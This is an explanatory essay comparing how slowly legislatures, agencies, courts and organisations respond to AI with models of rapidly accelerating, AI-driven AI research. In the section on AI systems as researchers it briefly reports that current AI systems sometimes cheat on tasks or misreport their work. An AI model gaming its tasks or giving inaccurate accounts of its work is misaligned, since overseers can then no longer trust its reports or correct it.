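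Marchant argues that the gap between technology and law is growing because technology is accelerating, many laws are written as if conditions will not change, and legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower. According to Marchant, this leaves some problems governed by obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. The US Clean Air Act is an example of a law written as if conditions would not change. In 1990 Congress tied a schedule of duties for polluted areas to the ozone standard of the time, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard every five years. When the agency changed the standard in 1997, the schedule no longer made sense, and years of litigation followed.

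There is good evidence that institutions respond slowly, at least for American agencies, but the evidence that change is accelerating is weaker. Proponents of that view often count scientific journals, patents or internet hosts, very few of which require a new law. For AI, the time horizons described above are better evidence, although they measure what AI can do, while most law concerns how technology is used.

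The two arguments also imply different remedies. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would solve Marchant's problem but not Collingridge's, because it would still not know what to put in them.

### Old laws, useful waiting and early mistakes

Regulators can sometimes respond without a new law. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Eighteen days later the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecommunications regulator, announced that a 1991 law on automated calls covered AI-generated voices. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority acted against the service under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU privacy law that had applied since 2018. OpenAI made changes and restored the service in Italy about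 four weeks later.

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) surveyed European experts on AI policy. One of them called regulatory lag an old argument that is "not universally true", and pointed to laws such as the GDPR that do not name particular technologies. Others on the panel thought that ChatGPT was hardly compatible with the GDPR and that the authorities had let it become established anyway. Both views can be right, because even when a law already covers a new technology, the authorities still have to enforce it.

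This objection refutes the claim that every new use of AI needs a new law, but it is weaker for dangers that old laws do not address. In 2022, for example, no general law in Europe or the United States required developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities and publish the results.

Waiting can also improve a law. Margan, in *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1*, describes part of the usual lag as planned, because regulators wait until they can tell a lasting technology from a passing one and can balance protection against innovation. The EU's AI Act supports this view, since passing the original proposal within 18 months would have given the EU a new law without rules for general-purpose models just as ChatGPT appeared.

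Waiting another year makes sense only if the improvement in the eventual rule is worth more than the harm done during that year plus the added difficulty of controlling the technology later. That improvement depends on somebody collecting evidence in the meantime, since officials learn very little from a year without testing or reporting. Margan himself doubts that "wait until it matures" suits AI, because the technology keeps changing while regulators draft rules.

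Acting early has its own dangers. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought such substances were rare, but later tests showed that about half of all chemicals could cause some cancer in animals at very high doses. Congress did not exempt pesticide residues until 1996, and the rest of the clause remains in force. In January 2025 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval of a red food dye because the clause required it to, although it explained that the way the dye causes cancer in male rats does not occur in humans.

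But most of the harm from the Delaney Clause came from how long Congress took to correct it. If legislators could amend laws quickly, they could try an early rule with little risk. The objection that early rules can be wrong therefore partly supports Marchant's side, because it is strongest where institutions are slowest.

### The EU AI Act, stage by stage

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants. According to Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), the proposal contained no definition of general-purpose AI and did not anticipate systems like ChatGPT.

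OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Six days later, the EU's national governments adopted a negotiating position that covered general-purpose AI but left the Commission to work out the duties later. The European Parliament included its own rules for such models in its June 2023 position. That autumn France, Germany and Italy pushed for self-regulation instead, and the question became one of the hardest in the final talks. Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023.

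For general-purpose models, the response divides into stages as follows.

| Stage | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | ChatGPT's release, November 2022 | Political deal, December 2023 | 12 |
| Decision | Political deal | Entry into force, August 2024 | 8 |
| Implementation, until duties apply | August 2024 | August 2025 | 12 |
| Implementation, until the Commission can impose fines | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 |

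Detection took almost no time, because anyone could try ChatGPT. The whole response took 44 months, and nearly three quarters of that came after the political deal. Some of this time was useful, because independent experts, with about 1,000 participants, drafted a code of practice that tells developers how to comply. They finished in July 2025, about two months late and three weeks before the duties began.

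The high-risk rules have taken much longer. Most were due to apply in August 2026, with another year for AI in products that EU safety laws already cover. Companies were waiting for harmonised standards, technical documents that spell out how to meet a legal requirement. A company that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 to produce the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

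In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the main deadline (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so the earliest high-risk duties will apply more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them. Missing standards were one reason for the delay, but Ojanen and colleagues link the proposal to growing geopolitical competition, so slow technical work does not explain all of it.

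The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* describes the AI Act as difficult to amend and possibly premature. The postponement took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, roughly a fifth as long as the original Act took, so amendment is clearly possible. But this amendment mainly gave companies relief, and a deadline forced everyone to decide. A proposal to add duties might take much longer.

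The Commission can make some changes through delegated acts, without a full new law. Parliament or the national governments can object to a delegated act, but they do not have to vote for it. Verfassungsblog explains that, during the negotiations, Parliament wanted to let the Commission add new areas to the high-risk list. The final Act allows it to add new uses only within the areas already listed. Adding an unexpected use of AI in a new area would therefore still require the ordinary procedure.

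### American rules and state laws

In the United States, Congress leaves most detailed rules to federal agencies. An agency normally gathers evidence, drafts a rule, publishes it for comment, replies to the comments and issues a final version. The White House reviews important rules before and after the comment period.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traced 16 rules through the rulemaking process in *Federal Rulemaking* (2009). They took about four years on average, ranging from one year to nearly 14. In *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), GAO examined 58 standards that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued between 1981 and 2010, and found that they took more than seven years on average and 19 in one case. GAO attributed these long timelines to growing procedural requirements, changing priorities and the demanding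 test that courts apply when someone challenges a rule.

Waiting periods written into the procedure account for only about a fifth of GAO's four-year average. The two White House reviews normally last up to 90 days each, a comment period is often 60 days, and a major rule usually takes effect at least 60 days after publication, for a total of 300 days if both reviews run to the limit. GAO's sample was only 16 rules, and some agencies skip the White House review, but most of the time evidently goes into research, drafting and internal disagreement.

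Agencies can also issue a rule in less than the four-year average by skipping the comment stage if they have good cause. GAO found in another report that agencies published about 35% of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first proposing them to the public.

Presidents can act faster, but their actions are easier to undo. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, 11 months after ChatGPT's release. In September 2024, the Commerce Department used the order to propose a rule requiring developers of the most powerful models to report regularly. It had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

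State legislatures have been quicker than Congress or the EU. California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Illinois has one law against discriminatory use of AI in employment and another that bars AI from providing therapy. The table includes these state laws and the federal Take It Down Act, which requires online platforms to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones.

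| Law | Introduced | Signed | Main duties apply | Years in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 | 6.6 |
| Illinois, AI in employment | February 2023 | August 2024 | January 2026 | 2.9 |
| US Take It Down Act | June 2024 | May 2025 | May 2026 | 1.9 |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 1.8 |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1.0 |
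| Illinois, AI in therapy | Early 2025 | August 2025 | August 2025 | About 0.5 |

These totals slightly understate how long the states took, because they start when a legislator introduced the successful bill. California had already debated a stricter bill, SB 1047, which a state senator introduced in February 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and SB 53 drew on their report. Counting from the failed bill's introduction, California took 23 months. In New York, the legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul then spent six months negotiating changes.

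The laws also have very different requirements. A ban on AI therapy can start at once because it only requires people to stop offering it. The EU's high-risk rules require companies to build risk management, documentation and human oversight into products before selling them. Even so, AI could advance much further during the longer delays. If capability doubles every seven months, it grows 3.3-fold during California's one year and more than 2,000-fold during the EU's 6.6 years.

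### Standards and courts

Technical standards take at least as long to produce as ordinary laws. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. Much of that time goes into successive drafts and votes by national members. Committees work largely by consensus among volunteers from companies, universities and governments, so a few determined opponents can delay a text.

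Courts can act without a new rule, but they need a dispute, and the parties need time to gather evidence and argue. According to federal court statistics, the median American civil case that reaches trial does so roughly three years after filing. In 2001, when an appeals court ruled on Microsoft's alleged abuse of its monopoly, the judges remarked that the conduct dated from six years earlier and that six years was like an eternity in the computer industry.

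An early AI copyright case also moved slowly. In May 2020, the publisher Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence, a start-up that had used the publisher's legal summaries to build an AI research tool. Ross closed in early 2021. A judge decided the central question of fair use in February 2025, four years after the product had disappeared, and an appeal followed.

Other cases have moved faster. A group of authors sued Anthropic in August 2024 over books it had used for training. The court ruled on fair use ten months later, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion about two months after that. A court can also act within days to order someone to stop if waiting would cause irreparable harm. But a trial court's ruling binds only the parties, so a rule for the whole industry may have to wait for appeals.

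### Emergency speed

Legislatures can pass laws within days, as those of the United States and Britain did in March 2020. The main text of the CARES Act, a relief package worth about $2 trillion, reached the US Senate on 19 March. The Senate passed it by 96 votes to none on 25 March, the House followed on 27 March, and President Trump signed it the same day. The British government also introduced its Coronavirus Bill on 19 March, and it became law six days later.

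The CARES Act took eight days to pass, but it became law eight weeks after the US government declared a public health emergency on 31 January. For most of those eight weeks, politicians were still working out how bad the epidemic would be and what to do about it. Once they agreed, the formal procedure took hardly any time.

Implementation was fast where a suitable channel already existed. The tax authority had bank details for millions of households and paid the first of them about two weeks after the signing. People whose details it lacked waited longer for a paper cheque. Banks began taking applications for a new small-business loan programme one week after the signing.

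The rush to issue pandemic business loans also made fraud easier, because officials had dropped or weakened checks that would have delayed the money. In 2023 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration, the agency responsible for the loans, estimated that more than $200 billion in two programmes had gone to potentially fraudulent borrowers. The agency's own estimate of likely fraud was about $36 billion.

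The authorisation of COVID-19 vaccines is a useful guide to which stages of a response can be shortened, because it required evidence as well as a decision. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 11 December. Developers overlapped trial phases that they would normally run one after another. Governments ordered doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so manufacturers could start production early. The FDA used an emergency power that Congress had created in 2004, so Congress did not have to pass a new law first.

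The trial itself could be shortened only so far. Volunteers received two doses three weeks apart, and enough people in the trial had to catch the disease for researchers to compare the vaccine with a placebo. The FDA also wanted at least two months of safety data after the last dose for half of the participants, a wait that more officials or longer working days could not have reduced.

It is less clear that the advisory meeting caused a delay. Pfizer and BioNTech applied on 20 November, and the FDA's outside advisers met in public on 10 December. The 15-day notice rule need not have caused this wait. An agency can give shorter notice in exceptional circumstances if it publishes its reasons, and FDA staff spent those weeks checking the trial data. The British regulator, which had reviewed data as they arrived and held no comparable public meeting, authorised the vaccine on 2 December. American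 authorisation came nine days later, but the public had been able to watch experts question the evidence.

Institutions can agree and decide in weeks instead of years when nearly everyone sees the same danger. They can also carry out a decision faster if somebody has already built the means to do it. Collecting evidence is hardest to speed up when it depends on waiting for events in the world. Developers can run many tests on an AI model in hours, but some safety research takes much longer, such as studying how workers' reliance on an AI system changes over a year.

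### Inside organisations

An organisation can change its own rules without new legislation, and some AI developers do so often. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025. Organisations that only use AI are often slower, particularly where a failure could cut off a city's water.

Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian organisations that run water, energy and communications services (*From Frontier to Shadow AI*, 2026). In all but one organisation, interviewees said that staff used AI tools without approval, mostly chatbots for writing, research and some coding. Some estimated that 80 or 90% of staff did so. The exception had blocked such tools early.

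One interviewee said that an organisation with five-year planning cycles is not nimble enough to take advantage of a new technology. Another said that an organisation on a four-year regulatory cycle could miss its chance if it had not foreseen the investment early. Two people's remarks don't establish the average response time of Australian utilities, but they explain a difference that several others described. Staff could open ChatGPT on their phones immediately, while an approved tool needed a budget, a security assessment and a contract.

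Staff at one organisation were using ChatGPT before it had a policy, and they continued afterwards. Approved tools such as Microsoft Copilot reduced unofficial use but did not end it. Suppliers also switched on AI features in software that the organisations had already approved, so a new capability could arrive without anyone deciding to buy it. One organisation's monitoring software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, so detection was working at least in part well before managers had decided how to respond.

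The same organisations could all act when someone gave them a clear instruction. DeepSeek was the only AI system that all of them had blocked, and they did so on government advice. In February 2025, about two weeks after the release of R1, the Australian government had ordered its own departments to remove DeepSeek's products. Blocking one product is much easier than deciding how thousands of employees may use AI, but the case suggests that part of the usual delay comes from uncertainty over who should decide.

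Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues relied on what managers knew or chose to tell them, so they may have missed some uses. None of the interviewees knew of unapproved AI agents or of any unapproved use in safety-critical work, and they described the incidents so far as minor. Slow approval did not stop people in these organisations from using AI, but it probably kept AI away from the pumps and the power grid.

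In mid-2024, Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts to a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds that looks for disagreements and options as well as consensus. Twenty-two people answered the first round and 19 answered the second, 29 different people in all. In the first round, 18 of the 22 thought it likely or very likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation.

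The forecast reflects the expectations of a small group of policy experts and does not measure how fast any government acts. Only about one in seven of those invited took part, and just three of the 41 responses came from industry. The panel's priorities are more informative than its forecast. Fifteen of 18 respondents rated adequate resources for enforcement as somewhat or very important for keeping the AI Act up to date, more than for any other option. Only half said the same of regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. If the panel is right, giving regulators enough skilled staff may shorten response times more than clever drafting of laws.

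### Legitimacy and mere delay

One panellist observed that democratic decisions are slow because all groups in society need a chance to be consulted. Comment periods, parliamentary debate, a defendant's right to reply and public advisory meetings take time for this reason, not because of inefficiency. People who have been able to argue their case are more likely to accept a decision that goes against them. Skipping these stages can waste time, since a court may strike down a rule that an agency made improperly.

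Abolishing public comment periods would speed up American rulemaking only slightly. A rule takes four years on average, and a 60-day comment period is about 4% of that. The public would also lose its main chance to object.

Other delays protect nobody. Margan counts disputes over which regulator is responsible for a product among the unhelpful causes of delay. The wait for Europe's missing standards is also unhelpful, as is the time files spend in queues at understaffed agencies. Making an approved chatbot wait for the next budget gives employees at an Australian utility no extra say. Budget cycles let owners and regulators control spending, but a reserve for unexpected needs would not prevent that.

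Transition periods are partly necessary, because companies need time to change their products and a law that nobody can obey on its first day will weaken respect for the law. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois employment law all start on 1 January, which suggests that legislators chose the dates partly for tidiness. Delegated acts gain speed by giving up some democratic approval, although Parliament and the national governments can still object or take the power back.

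Removing the pure delay would help a great deal, but legitimate disagreement also takes time. Even with no implementation time, the EU would have taken 20 months to agree and decide on its rules for general-purpose models, long enough for a capability that doubles every four months to grow 32-fold.

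## Conditions under which a transition becomes rapid

AI companies are trying to automate AI research. If they succeed, doubling times that already strain slow institutions could become much shorter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how this might lead to an intelligence explosion, which it defines as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

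The argument for a rapid transition rests on five premises: AI can do AI research; the extra research speeds up the improvement of algorithms; new improvements do not become hard to find too quickly; computing power, data and human judgement do not run short; and companies put the improved systems to work. The third and fourth premises have far less evidence behind them than the first, so someone can accept that AI will soon do most AI research and still doubt that progress will speed up much.

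Chan and colleagues focus on software improvements (better algorithms, training data and research methods) because the feedback loop in which better AI helps produce still better AI is fastest there. A company can use an improved model for research almost as soon as it exists, whereas better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

### AI systems as researchers

AI already does much of the work. Anthropic, for example, says AI completes 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision. Critics can point out that GPT-6 Astra fails some of OpenAI's own debugging problems, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days, and that current systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misreport their work. Chan and colleagues accept these points but argue that if time horizons keep doubling every three months, by mid-2028 AI will complete projects that take a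 person several months. That forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. If horizons instead doubled every seven months, starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, they would reach only about five working weeks by then.

If AI reaches the level of an expert researcher, the research workforce could grow far beyond the thousands of people the leading companies employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, OpenAI's daily output would equal the work of 20 million researchers, though the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million.

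The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more computing power than today's systems, which is doubtful given how much text newer models write. But the conclusion would hold even if this assumption were badly wrong. If an expert-level system needed 100 times as many tokens for a day's work, the same hardware would still run 200,000 researchers.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse make a related argument about growth rates in research generally. The number of human researchers grows slowly, while AI's capacity for research grows with the number of chips, the efficiency of the software and the quality of the models, all at once. According to *The Coming Intelligence Explosion*, an introductory essay, AI's cognitive labour is growing hundreds of times as fast as human cognitive labour. Suppose, for illustration, that people supply 100 units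 of research effort, growing by 4% a year, and AI supplies one unit, growing tenfold a year. The total would rise from 101 units today to 114 after one year, which hardly anyone would notice, then to 208 after two years and 1,112 after three.

Adding the two kinds of effort assumes that one can replace the other, which was largely untrue of the software developers Demirer and colleagues studied. The sum therefore shows what could happen once AI can do nearly the whole job, but exaggerates what could happen before then.

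### Whether ideas run out

Doubling the number of researchers does not double progress, because they duplicate one another's work and because people find the easy ideas first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, sustaining the same rate of progress has required more and more researchers. A standard equation from the economics of innovation captures both effects:

rate of improvement in A = E^λ × A^(1−β).

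Here A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ sets how much adding researchers helps, and β sets how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as the software improves.

Suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. Progress then speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above one. In a steadily growing field, each doubling of the research workforce brings r doublings of software efficiency. If r is above one, doubling the workforce more than doubles the software's efficiency, which in turn more than doubles the workforce.

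Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. The first two include values below 1, so the data for those subfields are compatible with progress that fades.

Chan and colleagues average these estimates to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. They calculate that after full automation, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the second would take 3.4 and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, which would take about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

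A λ of 1.40 is odd, however, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Ord (2026) notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that λ is at most one in the standard model, because researchers get in each other's way. Capping λ at one and leaving β at 1.01 would bring r just below one and remove the acceleration. Lowering both λ and β while keeping their ratio would only slow the acceleration, so that the tenfold speed-up took about 23 months instead of 17. The historical record does not determine these exponents precisely enough to choose between the two corrections.

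Chan and colleagues acknowledge a more serious bias. The estimates come from years when computing power grew very quickly, so some of the progress credited to research may have needed the extra chips. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools, which biases them in the opposite direction. Measuring research labour by the number of people who published papers could bias the result either way.

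### The feedback condition

AI could accelerate its own progress before it does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore look for the point at which acceleration becomes self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without added people, computing power or other outside inputs. They build the condition from elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself if

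return to research × response of research to capability × response of capability to algorithms > 1.

The return to research is the percentage by which algorithms eventually become more efficient when research effort rises by 1%, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Algorithms are more efficient when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given capability. The response of research to capability is the percentage by which a company's research effort rises when its AI becomes 1% more capable and its staff and chips stay the same. The response of capability to algorithms is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient and computing power for training stays fixed.

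The factors multiply because the effect passes through them one after another. Existing algorithms also affect the search for new ones directly, by making it easier or, more often, harder. Let s be this direct elasticity, q the elasticity of new improvements to research effort, e the response of research to capability and c the response of capability to algorithms. Improvements accelerate if s + q × e × c is greater than one. Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by 1 − s gives

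q/(1 − s) × e × c > 1,

and q/(1 − s) is the return to research. The rearrangement works as long as s is below one. Historical studies, including a 2025 report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, find that it is, so algorithmic progress would not accelerate on its own without help from AI or other growing inputs.

A moderate change in one factor can turn a fading boost from AI into a growing one. If, for illustration, the return to research is 0.8, the response of research to capability is 0.5 and the response of capability to algorithms is 2, their product is 0.8. A 1% improvement in algorithms then eventually brings a further 0.8%, then 0.64%, and so on, for a total gain of 5%. AI contributes a lot to its own improvement in this case, but each round of gains is smaller than the last. If the response of research to capability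 rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the product becomes 1.2, and the same 1% improvement brings a further 1.2%, then 1.44%, with each round larger than the one before.

### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues have rough data for two of the three factors. They put the return to research at about one, because algorithmic efficiency, research staff and computing power for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the relation between index scores and training compute gives 6.5 for the response of capability to algorithms. The response of research to capability must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7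 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

The figure for the actual gain comes from a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude, which works out to about 9% per point, compounded over 16 points (1.09^16 ≈ 4). The product of the three factors is then a little under 0.6, so acceleration would not yet sustain itself.

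Staff reported the fourfold gain themselves, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also applies to human tasks, while research needs computing power as well, so total research effort should rise by less. Anthropic's survey appeared with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the productivity gain does not correspond exactly to the gain in index points.

The 9% figure is also less reassuring because it averages over almost the whole period in which coding agents have existed, and AI's usefulness for research has probably grown faster recently. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent gain per point would be well above 15%.

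The threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of algorithmic progress that range from less than threefold to tenfold a year. If tenfold is right and research effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to about 7% a point, below the estimated 9%. But research effort may have grown faster too, which would lower the return and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power devoted to coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months.

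So the calibration cannot rule out that self-sustaining acceleration is near or has already begun. It does identify numbers that AI companies could measure, above all how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. Chan and colleagues conclude from the same work that newer systems are probably getting close to the threshold. They do seem to be getting closer, because AI's contribution to research is rising, but nobody outside the companies can say how close they are. In August 2025, before most of this evidence existed, forecasters consulted by METR thought it unlikely that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%.

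### Computing power, data and human judgement

A million AI systems doing research would still need computers for their experiments. Epoch AI estimated that about 10% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went into the final training of models it released, and nearly all the rest went into experiments and other training runs. If the number of AI researchers grew while the number of chips stayed the same, they might spend much of their time waiting for computing power.

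Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu asked in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* (2025) how well research labour can substitute for computing power. The limited data gave no clear answer, because the result depends on how large an experiment has to be. If small experiments reliably show what will work in a large model, many researchers can share the existing chips. If useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs, the data suggest that software alone cannot produce an intelligence explosion. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they would improve experiments and the largest training runs in the same proportion, so a company could still run only the same number of useful experiments.

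Researchers already extrapolate from very small training runs to large ones, and millions of AI researchers might learn to do it better. Algorithmic progress has so far been faster in large training runs than in small ones, which suggests that it depends on growing computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues argue that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. With a fixed supply of chips, they would have a reason to look for methods that make better use of small runs. Nobody has tested this at the frontier.

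A METR experiment offers more direct evidence that AI labour has limits. It measured how much AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Past contributors to the competition said that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but after a few thousand dollars they found almost nothing more. If this is typical, running ten times as many copies for ten times as long would add little. However, the published result comes from a single run on one task, and a better model could make more progress before levelling off.

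Data may run short as well. The supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's rate of progress, and people may be unable to demonstrate tasks for systems that outperform them. In mathematics and programming, developers get around this by letting models attempt problems and learn from whether the attempts succeed. Models can learn much of AI research the same way, since an agent can change a training program and see within hours whether it runs better. Feedback in biology can take longer because a model may have to wait for cells to grow.

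Human judgement limits the speed of research as long as some part of it needs people. Suppose AI does 90% of the work instantly and the staff move to the remaining 10%. Research becomes ten times as fast, and further improvements in the AI's own share cannot raise that limit. If AI does 99% of the work, the limit is 100 times. *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that if automation spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research, this limit can keep rising ahead of progress, so that hard tasks never stop the acceleration. This result is theoretical, and no one has good data on which tasks will stay difficult.

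Choosing what to work on next is often suggested as a task that could continue to depend on humans and so slow a transition. In an Anthropic comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models released in 2025 did so 50% of the time. Anthropic produced these figures itself, and choosing the next step in a project is easier than recognising which line of research is worth a year's work. Still, anyone who treats human taste as a permanent obstacle has to explain why continued improvement would not overcome it.

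### The time it takes to go round the loop

Even with enough chips, data and judgement, each improvement takes time, and training a leading model can take three months or more. Ord calls the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes the "generation time", and shows that it matters more than most models of the loop account for.

Many equations for an intelligence explosion produce a curve that rises to infinity by a particular date. Ord illustrates this with a toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose that AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, by which point there have been infinitely many doublings. This happens only because the time for each round of improvement shrinks towards zero. If every round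 takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number fit into any period, so the curve can't reach infinity, however much each round achieves.

Eth and Davidson considered AI that speeds up its own training, which would shorten the generation time with every round. They did not claim that this could go on forever, and Ord expects the generation time to reach a fixed minimum.

Progress can still be very fast when each generation of AI takes some minimum time to develop. Suppose each generation takes three months, and four successive generations improve AI by factors of 2, 4, 8 and 16. After a year, AI is 1,024 times better on whatever measure the factors refer to, compared with 16 times better if each generation had only doubled it. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for a curve that reaches infinity in finite time, while Chan and colleagues require only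 that years of progress shrink to months. Even the weaker version would be too fast for a regulator who needs two years to respond. Companies can also improve a finished model through further training and better tools, so some kinds of progress may take less than three months.

### Growth spurts and narrow progress

Progress could speed up for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern, which they call a growth spurt, because AI will be much better at improving some parts of model training than others.

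Training a model might consist of two processes that each use half the computing power, only one of which AI can improve. If AI makes that process ten times as efficient, training needs 55% of the original computing power, so it becomes about 1.8 times as efficient overall. Making the same process 100 times as efficient raises the overall gain only to 1.98, and the gain can never reach two because the other process has not changed. The feedback condition may hold, and progress accelerate, while the improvable process still uses much of the computing power, but further improvements hardly matter once it uses little.

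Spurts can also end because a process is near its limit. A program that already uses half the theoretical power of a chip can become at most twice as efficient. AI probably helps most with tasks where results can be checked automatically with little computation, such as making a finished model run faster. It helps less with designing new kinds of model, where checking an idea may take a large training run. A few months of acceleration would therefore be weak evidence that an explosion had started. A spurt could still do harm if AI gained a dangerous capability before it ended.

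The acceleration might also be limited to what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, because the feedback condition includes only those that help to improve algorithms. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples in one year and triples twice in the next. If the first year's tripling adds ten points to AI's broader abilities but each of the second year's adds only four, those abilities rise by ten points and then by eight, so broad progress slows even though algorithmic progress accelerates.

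Progress would then be uneven, with breakthroughs in mathematics, software and perhaps computational chemistry while messier fields changed little. This would fit the results described earlier, in which models at the top of the capability rankings still fell short as employees. But the separation might not last, because a system built only to optimise benchmarks could discover an algorithm that learns from very few examples, which its developer could then apply to nearly everything.

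### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

In *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds* (Open Philanthropy, 2023), Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could readily automate all of them. "Readily" means that organisations would profit from automating the task and could make the necessary changes within a year if they gave it priority. AI at the 20% mark could add about $10 trillion a year to world output if people used it wherever it was profitable.

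In the model, the time is a distance divided by a speed. The distance is how much more effective compute the stronger AI takes to train than the weaker one. Davidson's best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he considers anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The speed is the product of gains from better algorithms, cheaper chips and more spending on the largest training run. As AI becomes able to do more tasks, it speeds up research on algorithms and chips and raises the income that pays for both.

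| Version of the estimate | Time from 20% to 100% of tasks |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, simple calculation | 8 years |
| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 years |
| The same, with AI helping in research and the economy | 5 years |
| Median after varying all the uncertain inputs | 3 years |

The range around the median is wide, with a 10% chance of less than about ten months and a 10% chance of more than 12 years. Davidson also guesses that AI would take less than a year to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them, because research effort on software would rise more than tenfold.

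A transition can be continuous and still be too fast for institutions. In the model, increasing effective compute 10,000-fold takes about 13 doublings, so doing it in three years means a doubling every 2.7 months on average. AI passes through every level between 20% and 100% on the way, and someone watching closely would see each one. The whole transition would still take less time than the 44 months that the EU needed for its rules on general-purpose models.

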